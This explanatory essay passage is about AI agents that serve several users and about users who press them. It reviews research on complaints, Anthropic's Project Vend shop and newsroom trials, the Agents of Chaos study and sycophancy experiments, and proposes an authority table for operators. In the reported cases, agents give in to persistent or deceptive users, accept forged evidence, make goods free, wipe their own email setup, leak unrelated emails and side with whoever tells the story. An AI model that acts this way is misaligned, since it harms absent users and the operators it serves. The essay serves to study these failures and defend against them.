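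When the researchers surveyed 559 customers who had received at least two replies, only 11% thought the airline had solved their problem, and 53% felt worse afterwards. The same researchers found in *What Drives Successful Complaint Resolutions on Social Media* (2017) that people with more followers were more often satisfied with how one major airline had dealt with them, so their advantage may have gone beyond getting more attention.

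Nobody assigned followers at random, so these studies can't prove that follower count caused the difference. Popular users may write more persuasive complaints in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But the researchers could see almost everything the airline's staff saw, so a hidden cause is less likely than in most observational research.

In its guide for companies, Twitter suggested testing any rule for deciding whom to answer first by asking, "If these criteria became public, would they embarrass you?" The research group could ask the same about its agent's reasons for giving Ana more hours.

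### Advantage without a complaint

People can also benefit from pressure that nobody has applied yet. *Middle-Class Political Activism and Middle-Class Advantage in Relation to Public Services* (Matthews and Hastings, 2013) reviews research from the UK, the US and Scandinavia on how middle-class people come to receive more than their share of public services. The review uses realist synthesis, a method that draws on existing studies to work out how something happens and in what circumstances, instead of calculating an average effect.

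Part of the explanation was deliberate effort. Middle-class people were more likely to organise in groups that officials listened to, and individually they complained more often and more forcefully. They also tended to talk like the professionals they dealt with. In some of the studies, family doctors admitted giving articulate patients more information or sending them to specialists. Policies also sometimes treated middle-class needs as the norm, for example when a council gave affluent neighbourhoods more street-cleaning capacity.

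In *Connectivity and conflict in periods of austerity*, an earlier account of the same review, Hastings and Matthews conclude that users' deliberate actions explain only part of the advantage. Providers also anticipated middle-class complaints when designing policies and when deciding individual cases. An operator could do the same by writing a generous rule for a department known to be difficult. The agent might then treat requests the same whether or not users press, and that department would still get more.

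Some people who complain say that doing so raises standards for everyone. The review found little evidence that other users benefited, and suggested that some groups may gain at others' expense. It also found too little evidence to say how large the middle-class advantage is. Most of the studies documented specific benefits, such as a changed planning decision or a place at a favoured school, without measuring what other people lost.

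### Politeness, complaints and threats

*From Passive Recipients to Active Participants* (Ricotta, Generet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 studies of encounters between citizens and frontline officials, mostly in European welfare services. It records what citizens did and, where a study gave enough detail, how officials responded. An official who "moves towards" a citizen bends a rule or does more than the job requires. One who "moves away" avoids the person or rations attention, and one who "moves against" the person applies the rules rigidly.

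| What the citizen did | Reported cases | Official moved towards | Moved away | Moved against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with rules and expectations | 52 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Tried to persuade | 48 | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Opposed the official or the rules | 108 | 31% | 42% | 27% |

Officials moved towards citizens in 60% of cases of negotiation, 45% of cases of lying and manipulation, 29% of cases of aggression and 27% of complaints. Aggression sometimes worked because officials feared retaliation. Some child protection workers in the UK did not report threats from the parents they were investigating.

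These percentages describe cases that researchers chose to write about, mostly in qualitative studies, so they do not show how often a tactic works. Ricotta and colleagues call their findings exploratory. An official's response can also cause the tactic, since people may be polite because the official has been kind to them. The reviewers could link an official's response to a citizen's withdrawal in only three cases, so the table includes almost no one who gave up.

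Ricotta and colleagues counted asking for help as compliance, so their high figure for compliance need not conflict with Calarco's account of quiet pupils losing out. Someone who politely asks for help with a form is doing what Ellen did and Jesse mostly didn't. The medical trial and the airline study also suggest that people gain by asking clearly and describing their difficulty, and that hostility is a poor tactic. An operator who guarded only against rude users would therefore miss many of the most effective ones, such as Ana, who could get her extra hours by sending six friendly messages.

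### Why wrong refusals are louder than wrong grants

Calarco's teachers had good reason to fear saying no, as does anyone whose managers judge them by complaints. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), the economist Canice Prendergast explains that managers can't check every decision, so they rely on clients to point out mistakes. People who are wrongly refused a benefit will often complain, but those who wrongly receive one have no reason to, so that kind of mistake stays hidden. Officials who want to avoid trouble therefore have an incentive to say yes.

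Suppose two officials each receive 100 requests, 40 of them eligible, and half of the people they refuse complain. One decides every case correctly, so he refuses 60 requests and receives 30 complaints, none of them justified. The other grants every request and makes 60 errors but receives no complaints, so a manager who counted complaints would prefer him.

An official who can tell who will complain has an even easier way to avoid trouble.

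| What the official does | Ineligible requests granted | Eligible requests refused | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every case correctly | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Grants everything | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives in only to ineligible people who would complain | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Has 40 places and gives them all to people who would complain | At least 20 | At least 20 | 10 |

In the third row, the official makes half as many errors as they would by granting every request, and still receives no complaints. But 30 ineligible people get what they want while another 30 with equally weak cases do not, only because the second group would accept a refusal. In the last row, there are 40 places, just enough for the eligible people. Fifty of the 100 applicants would complain if refused, 20 of them eligible and 30 not. Giving all the places to people from this group leaves only 10 to complain, but the 20 eligible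 people who would not complain get nothing.

Prendergast's argument is a theoretical model, but Calarco's interviews suggest that teachers do feel this pressure. Doctors have some reason to feel it too. In an observational study of one family practice described by 2 Minute Medicine, patients were less satisfied after visits in which the clinician denied a request, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between patients. Refusals of referrals and pain medication were among those linked to the largest drops in satisfaction, while refusals of antibiotics made no clear difference. Some US payment systems take patient satisfaction into account, so a correct refusal may cost a doctor money. The pressure would be weaker if unjustified complaints had no consequences for the official, but even a complaint that fails takes time to answer.

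Prendergast also showed why organisations that understand the problem may ignore some legitimate complaints, take longer over decisions or be biased against the client when they investigate. Taking every complaint at face value would encourage officials to give in. These responses make pressing less rewarding, but they also hurt people with good grounds for complaint.

The operator of a shared agent can give it the same incentive to yield that people have when they dread meeting an angry parent. The operator might read users' complaints each month and change the agent's instructions until there are fewer of them. Of the agent's mistakes, only wrong refusals will prompt changes, so it will gradually become more lenient towards people who complain. The operator would see the harm only by reviewing grants as well as refusals.

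### Does persistence show need?

A serious argument for listening to people who persist is that those who need something badly should be willing to try harder for it, so their effort may reveal a need that an official can't observe directly. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser developed this idea in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). An agency can make help tiresome to get, for example through queues or tedious forms. This wastes people's time, but the agency may still do more good overall if the trouble mainly deters those who would gain little.

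The argument depends on what the effort costs each person. Let $v_i$ be the value of the help to person $i$, and $c_i$ the cost to that person of asking again. Leaving aside the chance of failure, person $i$ persists when

$$v_i > c_i$$

If asking again is equally hard for everyone, users who persist value the help more than those who stop, but otherwise they may just find asking easier. Suppose ten extra hours are worth 30 points to Dev and 10 to Ana. Dev is new and hates to seem demanding, so he would give up 40 points to avoid sending another message, while Ana would give up only 1. Ana writes again and Dev doesn't, although the hours are worth three times as much to him.

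In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happens when applying for disability benefits gets harder. They looked at closures of US Social Security offices, where staff help people apply. They compared areas that lost an office with areas that lost one later, which is better evidence of cause than comparing places with and without offices. After a closure, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10%, and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%.

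If the closures had mainly put off people with weak claims, the number of recipients should have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of applications. Suppose that 1,000 people used to apply and 500 succeeded. After the closure, 900 apply and 420 succeed, so the success rate drops from 50% to about 47%. Some people who would have qualified must have stopped applying, or applied without the help they needed to make their case. Benefits fell most among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. Deshpande and Li concluded that the extra difficulty had made the programme worse at reaching people who met its standards.

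The result shows that an obstacle can worsen targeting when people differ in how well they cope with it. Calarco's pupils differed in this way, and so did the students willing to pay for the chance to ask for a regrade. Nichols and Zeckhauser said only that an obstacle can improve targeting in the right conditions, so the result doesn't refute them.

Asking is usually a better way for a shared agent to learn about need. It could ask Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev the same question, such as what would happen if their job waited a week. This would still favour people who write well or exaggerate, but Dev would no longer have to decide whether he was entitled to bring it up.

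### When AI writes the appeal

Persistence can be evidence of need only while it takes effort, and language models now do much of the work. Suppose an office initially refuses all 100 people in the earlier example, 40 of whom are eligible. If an appeal takes an evening to write, perhaps 60% of the eligible people and 20% of the others will appeal. The office then receives 36 appeals, 24 of them from eligible people. An appeal is useful evidence in this case because 67% of the people who appeal are eligible, compared with 40% of everyone who was refused.

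Now suppose an AI system writes the appeal in a minute, and 90% of eligible people and 85% of the others send one. The office receives 87 appeals, 36 of them from eligible people. That is 41%, almost the same as the 40% among the original applicants. The office has more than twice as many appeals to read, and it can learn almost nothing about whether someone is eligible from the fact that they appealed.

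These rates are invented, but AI-written complaints are already common. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, estimates that by late 2024 a language model had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that forwards complaints to banks and other financial firms. The method estimates this share from changes in word use across many documents, so it can't reliably identify a single AI-written complaint.

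AI help also seems to make complaints more effective. In *Large Language Models can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment*, Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim found that complaints to the same agency were more likely to win some form of relief from the company if a detection tool judged them likely to be AI-written. People who use AI may have stronger cases, so this alone doesn't show that the writing helped. But in separate experiments, Shin and Kim found that editing with a language model made complaints more persuasive.

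The Guardian article *AI-powered nimbyism could grind UK planning system to a halt* (2025) describes Objector, a service that uses AI to find grounds for opposing a planning application and to write the objection. Its founders built it after a planning dispute of their own that they estimated had taken them hundreds of hours. A local council could once infer something about how strongly a resident felt from a long, well-researched objection, but now it can infer much less.

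Ignoring AI-written appeals would be a mistake. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI use in areas with less education, so the technology may be helping people who used to struggle to put a case in writing. A model could have told Jesse that it was reasonable to ask about his lost homework and helped him word the request. An AI-written appeal may also contain a fact that the official needs but the applicant wouldn't have thought to mention.

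The volume of appeals is less of a problem for a shared agent than for a council, since the agent can read 87 of them as easily as 36. But it can learn very little from their number, length or polish, because Ana's AI assistant can send it a new, well-argued message every hour. The agent can still use facts it can check. If Ana says her last three runs crashed, it can confirm this in the computing cluster's logs, no matter who wrote the message or how many times she sent it.

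## How AI agents respond when users press

A shared agent can read all six of Ana's messages without giving the sixth more weight than the first, but experiments are needed to find out whether agents do this in practice. The fullest public account of one agent serving many customers comes from a small shop that Anthropic opened in its San Francisco office in 2025.

### Discounts in an office shop

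Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It was instructed to make a profit. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

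Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes. Many other customers then used those discounts to lower the prices it had already quoted them. Claudius also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, a dense metal block that had become a craze in the office. A concession therefore cost the shop more than the money lost on one sale, because the next customer could cite it to ask for a lower price. Anyone who didn't know about the discounts, or didn't like to ask, presumably went on paying full price.

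One employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

In December, Anthropic reported on a second phase in a sequel also called *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had better tools for tracking customers and costs. It also had a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. After Cash arrived, there were about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved roughly 89% of them.

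The agent's leniency had shifted from discounts to refunds and credits. A discount gives up part of the price, but Anthropic points out that a refund or a credit gives up all of it. An example with invented prices and starting numbers shows how this shift could leave a shop worse off, even with the changes Anthropic reported.

| Concession | Before the manager | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, $2 each | 100, costing $200 | 20, costing $40 |
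| Free items, $5 each | 10, costing $50 | 5, costing $25 |
| Refunds, $10 each | 10, costing $100 | 30, costing $300 |
| Store credits, $10 each | 10, costing $100 | 20, costing $200 |
| Total | $450 | $565 |

The total cost of leniency rose by about a quarter, but an operator who watched only the discounts would think the problem was nearly solved. The research group could make the same mistake by forbidding only extra hours, since the agent might instead give Ana an earlier start, a faster processor or more of its help.

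The real shop started to make money. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager, and gives more credit to clearer instructions and set procedures. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Because the models, tools, instructions and customers all changed during the same months, it is unclear how much any one change helped.

Cash, the manager that failed, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was a poor substitute for the colleague with a different temperament that Zacka thought a good office needs. Claudius also brought the requests to Cash on the customers' behalf, and nobody argued for refusing them.

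Claudius also too readily believed what people told it about others. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee said their entire part of the organisation supported one suggestion, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Ana could similarly tell the research group's agent that everyone had agreed to let her job go first.

### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal try the shop for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, wrote in an article republished by To Vima that Claudius was strict about the rules while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it. She then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, and it became less strict as they negotiated. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it before it announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. A colleague then made a false claim about company rules,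 and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, the newsroom received the version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a manager agent, Seymour Cash. For a while it refused price cuts and special orders. Then the same reporter presented forged evidence that Seymour Cash had lost its authority. The two agents discussed it, gave in, and made everything free again.

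Persistence and deception worked together here, and they call for different defences. An agent can disregard the hundredth repetition of a request, but a false claim looks like new information, so the agent has to check it with someone who would know.

The journalists were trying to break the shop at Anthropic's invitation, so their success is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would manage it. It is also unclear why the agent held firm with a few users and gave way with many, because the number of people, the length of the conversations and the effort to defeat it all increased together. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, may have filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals and rules. If so, a busy channel could have the same effect even when nobody is pressing the agent.

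When the shop's rules broke down, every customer could have free snacks, and Anthropic's project paid for them. The research group has no outside party to cover such a loss. If its agent gave Ana 20 more hours after 140 messages, those hours would have to come from Ben, Chloe, Dev or Eve.

### Whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in agents with much more power than a shopkeeper. They gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a computer, and connected them to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and was its main principal, but other people could also talk to it. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers used the agents for two weeks, and many tried to make them fail.

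In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so after checking with the researcher again, it wiped its own email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The email was still on the provider's server. In another case, a person requesting emails told the same agent that time was running out, and it handed over a list of 124, most of which had nothing to do with that person.

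This agent had also wronged researchers by publishing their names without their consent. One researcher rejected each remedy it offered as inadequate, and it kept offering larger ones until it agreed to leave the server. This case resembles ordinary pressure more than an outright trick does, because people who press often have a real grievance. The agent had reason to make amends but no standard for deciding when it had done enough.

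Shapira and colleagues concluded that agents default to "satisfying whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". They attribute this partly to the lack of a stakeholder model, a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is talking to, who else its actions might affect and what it owes each of them. In the formula for serving several principals, such an agent has no settled list of people to include in the sum and no settled weights for them, so it has to infer both from a conversation in which Ana has written six messages and Eve none. A written statement of who the owner is helps only partly, because the model receives instructions and everything else as one stream of text and can't reliably verify who wrote which part.

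The agents also resisted pressure in several cases. One refused to pass harmful instructions on to other agents, no matter how the researcher reworded or disguised the request. Another refused to forge an email's sender despite flattery and assurances that it was only an exercise. An agent that had already revealed private emails refused to alter the stored records, even when the person asking argued at length that the agent was supposed to alter them. Two agents rejected a message from someone impersonating their owner, but they checked it by asking the same account that the message said an impostor controlled.

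Most of the requests the agents refused looked harmful in themselves. The agents did much worse when a request looked ordinary and the harm depended on who was asking or who would lose out. Most requests to a shared agent are of this second kind. A request for 60 hours of computing time, for example, isn't suspicious in itself, and the agent has to take the other members into account to see why it might refuse.

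When a researcher asked each of two agents with the same owner and underlying model to move a file, one refused and the other complied. They later discussed it, and the one that had refused persuaded the other to be more careful. Agents that share a model therefore don't always make the same decisions, and a second agent can sometimes object, which Seymour Cash rarely did. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures could happen, and did not try to estimate how often they do.

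### Promises to someone who isn't there

In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) report failure rates for newer models from a controlled experiment, dated October 2026, in which nobody has to press the agent. They wrote scripts for a workplace channel in which a team member, say Alice, asks a shared agent to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda is final. The agent promises to do it. After some unrelated conversation, someone else tells it not to bother. Alice says nothing more in the channel, but she will answer if the agent asks her. The researchers recorded whether the agent kept its promise.

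The two models in the table almost always obeyed a cancellation from Alice. They obeyed cancellations from other people nearly as often when the operator had given them no policy on who could cancel.

| Who cancels, with no policy | Qwen3.8-27B drops the promise | gpt-6.1-sol drops the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31% | 17% |
| A colleague, directly | 89% | 83% |
| Alice's manager, directly | 97% | 100% |

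The first row shows how often the agent failed to act even though nobody had cancelled. Some of these failures came from one task in which Alice left out the text of an announcement, so the agent asked for it and didn't post anything. One calm sentence from a colleague was usually enough to make the agent break a promise to someone else. Each figure rests on only 36 runs, but the gap between the first two rows is far too large to be due to chance.

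Organisations differ on whether a manager may cancel an employee's request, so the results in the last row aren't necessarily mistakes. Rank had a clearer effect when people only hinted that the task was no longer needed. After a colleague's hint, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 22% of runs, compared with 86% after the manager's.

Wei and colleagues also tested the reverse situation, in which Alice cancelled her own request and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead after all. Five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs. Only gpt-6.1-sol mostly resisted, obeying in 8%. The other models usually followed whoever spoke last, whether that person wanted the task done or dropped.

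A one-paragraph policy helped the stronger models a great deal. It stated that only the person who made a request, or someone that person named, could cancel it, and that the agent should check any other cancellation with the requester. Without the policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped promises without asking in 28% of the runs where someone with no right to cancel told it to or hinted that it should. The policy reduced that rate to 1%. Weaker models had other problems that the policy didn't solve. For example, Qwen3.5-9B often acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then did the task anyway.

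The improvement suggests that gpt-6.1-sol could tell the people in the channel apart but had not been told what the difference meant. This result is more encouraging than the newsroom trial, although nobody in these scripts argued back. The test would be harder if a colleague replied five times that Alice wouldn't mind.

### Siding with the person who tells the story

Sycophancy is researchers' term for an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too readily. One form, "stance instability under pressure", is almost exactly what users who press an agent are trying to produce. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) defines it as abandoning a correct or well-reasoned position because the user pushed back without offering new information, arguments or context. The paper's classification also includes the opposite error, false balance towards absent parties, in which a model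 hedges a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. An agent can therefore fail Ana by inventing objections on Eve's behalf, as well as fail Eve by forgetting her.

In a dispute, sycophancy usually means siding with the person who describes it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

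Cheng and colleagues then studied how such answers affect people. In one of three experiments, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. The researchers set up one version of the model to endorse the participant's behaviour and another to disapprove of it. Participants who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from disapproval.

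The endorsing answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, yet participants often called the agreeable models "objective" or "fair". A model that behaves this way would make a poor "impartial referee", the role OpenAI had suggested ChatGPT could play in a group chat. Agreeing with users could also increase the pressure on a shared agent. If Ana complains to it about Chloe's use of the cluster and it agrees with her, she may come back more aggrieved and quote the agent to support her complaint.

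### Both sides of one dispute

A test that presents only one side of a story can't fully distinguish sycophancy from leniency, because a model that excuses everyone will also excuse the user. Giving the same model each person's account in turn reveals more. If the model tells Ana that Chloe was wrong to take the Thursday slot, and tells Chloe that Ana was wrong to complain, it has flattered at least one of them. They might not find out if the product keeps their conversations separate.

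Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran this test with 1,000 disputes from the Reddit forum. They took the test from ELEPHANT, a set of sycophancy tests that Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Social Sycophancy*. In each original post, the forum had cleared the person telling the story. A second version told the same story from the side of the person at fault. The model had to say, without explanation, whether the teller was at fault, and Klem and Peters counted how often it cleared both tellers. They ran each model through its API, which developers use to build on it, and through its public app or website.

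| Model | Cleared both tellers through the API | Cleared both tellers in the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models cleared both tellers much more often in the consumer product, while DeepSeek's model did so less often. Consumer products usually add their own instructions, which may ask for a warmer manner, but the study couldn't identify the cause of the changes. An operator can't assume that a model's published score will hold in a product with its own instructions and memory.

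This test doesn't fully rule out leniency as an explanation. The model had only two answers to choose from, so if it thought neither person had done much wrong, it had to clear both. DeepSeek's 82% might mean that it took each teller's side, or that it rarely blamed anyone.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the model both accounts at once and making it choose a winner. The study covers 60 disputes. For each, the researchers wrote the same facts from the point of view of each party, and then swapped which party was "me" and which was "them". They also swapped the order of the two accounts. The effect of being the one who asks can be written as

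$$\text{siding effect} = \Pr(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A is "me"}) - \Pr(\text{A wins} \mid \text{A is "them"})$$

If an agent finds for Ana in 70% of runs when she is asking and in 40% when Chloe is asking, the effect is 30 percentage points. For an agent that decides on the facts alone, the effect is zero, however lenient or strict the agent is.

The researchers also tested a remedy in which each model could consult a copy of itself that couldn't see which party was asking. The models mostly accepted the copy's verdict, which brought their decisions into line with those of a model that had never known who was asking. A shared agent could consult such a copy about Ana and Chloe's dispute if it had heard from both, but the method can't supply Eve's side if she hasn't given it.

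Reasoning before answering may help too. In a short course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, was less prone to side with both tellers.

Some other measures of sycophancy are less useful here. *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT's scores for single replies because they count warmth as sycophancy, whereas the two-sided test more directly measures whether the verdict depends on who is asking. A good agent may well tell Ana that it understands why the deadline worries her. The group should be concerned only if the agent gives her more hours because of that sympathy.

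### Does training reward pleasing the person present?

After the first phase of the shop, Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. After the second, it compared the agents' outlook to that of "a friend who just wants to be nice". Shapira and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the agent that kept making larger concessions.

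The theory is easiest to see in preference training, the usual method of comparing and scoring answers. For two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same conversation $x$, developers commonly fit the scores $r$ so that

$$\Pr(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

Let $x$ be Ana's request. One answer gives her all 60 hours, and the other gives her 45 and explains that Eve needs the rest. If three out of four raters put themselves in Ana's place and prefer the first answer, its score will be about 1.1 higher, and training will push the model towards answers like it. Eve isn't in the conversation and nobody asks her to rate it, so her loss lowers that score only if a rater happens to think of her.

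There is good evidence that people reward agreement. Participants in the three experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the same source for advice in the two experiments for which the researchers give a percentage. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that the datasets of preferred and rejected answers that developers use in training implicitly rewarded sycophancy too.

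Preference training may not be the source of most sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at successive stages of training. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text, then learns from example answers, and then from preferences between answers. The table gives results from two of the three tests, and higher figures mean more sycophancy.

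| Test | Model | After predicting text | After example answers | After preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Validates the user, avoids being direct or accepts the user's framing | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
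| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Across the three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the test most like Ana's repeated messages, the models gave in most often before they were trained as assistants, and preference training made two of the three less likely to give in. The social scores rose sharply when the models learned from example answers, though given the objection in *FIGS*, this may partly reflect ordinary politeness.

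These results seriously weaken the claim that user ratings are the main cause, at least for the models tested. Those models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a company that trains on ratings from millions of users may produce a stronger effect. The example answers could also have come from models that had already learned from ratings. Ratings are still a plausible contributor, but training can leave out people like Eve without them, because someone who writes an ideal answer to Ana's request can forget Eve as easily as someone who rates one.

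An operator can also recreate the problem after deployment. If the research group adjusted its agent to earn more approval from the people it answered, it would repeat the mistake of judging officials by complaints, because neither approval nor complaints include the views of people who never wrote.

A rival explanation gives less weight to approval of any kind. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models tend to adopt claims that appear in the text they are given, whoever makes them. The researchers added a false claim to factual questions and found that models could be just as "sycophantic" towards other sources as towards the user. When a source that seemed reliable contradicted the user, the models sided with the source more often. These results may not carry over from factual questions to a dispute about who deserves more hours. If they do, Ana's advantage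 may come partly from her claims making up most of the text the agent reads, and showing it the cluster's logs and the other members' needs could reduce that advantage.

Making a model more stubborn can be risky. In the same study, an intervention inside the model substantially reduced sycophancy but also made the model worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. An agent altered in this way might ignore Ana's sixth message, but also a log showing that her last three runs had crashed.

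## Setting out who may decide what

Wei and colleagues almost stopped gpt-6.1-sol from breaking promises by adding one paragraph about who could cancel them. An operator has to settle who may decide each matter the agent handles, not just that one. A good first step is a table of the people involved, what each may decide, and how the agent confirms who is speaking.

### An authority table for the research group

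Suppose Farid leads the research group and is the agent's operator. After talking to the others, he might write the following.

| Person | May decide | How the agent confirms who is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Farid | The rules for dividing the hours, and changes to this table | Signed-in account, plus an edit to a policy page that every member can read |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve | What to request, whether to change or withdraw their own request, and whether to give away hours they have received | Signed-in account |
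| Dev, who also looks after the machines | When the machines stop for maintenance | Signed-in account, plus an entry in the maintenance calendar |
| Chloe, Farid's deputy until 31 January | Urgent changes to the rules while Farid is away, but not changes to this table | Signed-in account, plus Farid's note naming her on the policy page |
| A cloud company's sales representative | Nothing, but may supply information | The agent checks any offer with Farid before relying on it |

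The agent has some authority too, since it divides the hours each Monday within Farid's rules.

The table assigns authority by matter. Dev, the newest member, can stop Ana's job for maintenance, but that doesn't give him a say in how many hours she gets. Farid leads the group, but he can't quietly withdraw Ben's request. To give Ben fewer hours, he has to change a rule that applies to everyone, on a page everyone can read. Another group might let its leader overrule individual requests. Each group should decide this before two people disagree, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

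Seniority may be a good reason to give someone a place in the table, but the agent shouldn't use it afterwards to overrule the table. Nor should it overrule the table because someone writes well or posts often. If Ana explains clearly why an interruption would ruin her job, the agent can take that into account wherever the rules leave room, but her explanation doesn't give her authority over the decision. Sending six messages also shouldn't weaken her authority over matters that are hers to decide, such as whether to withdraw her own request.

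Job titles can influence a model even when it has been told that authority depends on something else. In an experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models that authority belonged to whoever owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 63.6% of the requirements it should have met, compared with 70.3% when titles and authority agreed. Three other models showed no clear change. An operator can reduce this risk by leaving out job titles that don't affect who decides.

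The last column of the table needs as much care as the others. Chat models usually receive a conversation in a format with one slot for "the user", so the software around a shared agent has to write each speaker's name into the text. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking names, and the choice made little difference to how well models protected information. But names in the text can be faked. Ana could paste in a line that looks like a message from Farid, so the software should take the name from the sender's account and attach it in a way that users can't imitate.

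Accounts can also be taken over, so decisions that affect everyone need to be confirmed through a separate channel. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that asked a suspect account whether it was genuine had no such channel. Farid's policy page provides one, as long as only he can edit it. The table should also be separate from the agent's ordinary memory, which users may be able to change.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI leave to the operator

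Developers publish general rules on whose instructions their models should follow. Anthropic sets out its rules for Claude in *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026). The company's summary, *Claude’s new constitution*, lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. The chapter *Understanding Principals* gives Anthropic "the highest level of authority", and operators normally come next.

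This ranking places Farid, the operator, above the members, but it doesn't settle who ranks higher between Ana and Ben because both are users. The constitution allows the operator to tell Claude how to prioritise different users. One user may then have authority over a project's design and another over its resources, much as in an ordinary organisation. This arrangement is close to the research group's table, but Anthropic leaves it to the operator to write such a table.

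OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026, explaining the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its ranking, the chain of command, gives every instruction an authority level. In a conflict, the model should put "the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions" first, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. OpenAI sets the outer limits. Developers, here the operators, direct an application within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this order as "fundamentally unchanged" by the revision.

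The chain of command also puts Ana and Ben at the same level. If Farid puts the authority table in the developer's instructions, it outranks anything Ana writes as a user. Otherwise, the chain of command gives the model no reason to prefer Dev's maintenance notice to Ana's demand that her job keep running.

A shared agent also complicates the parts of the Model Spec that a user can switch off. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override any principle at user level, and that OpenAI moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects to that level. This makes sense when one person bears the consequences, but Ana might tell the agent not to worry about side effects when the main side effect is a delay to Ben's job. The operator should therefore say which protections users may waive only for themselves.

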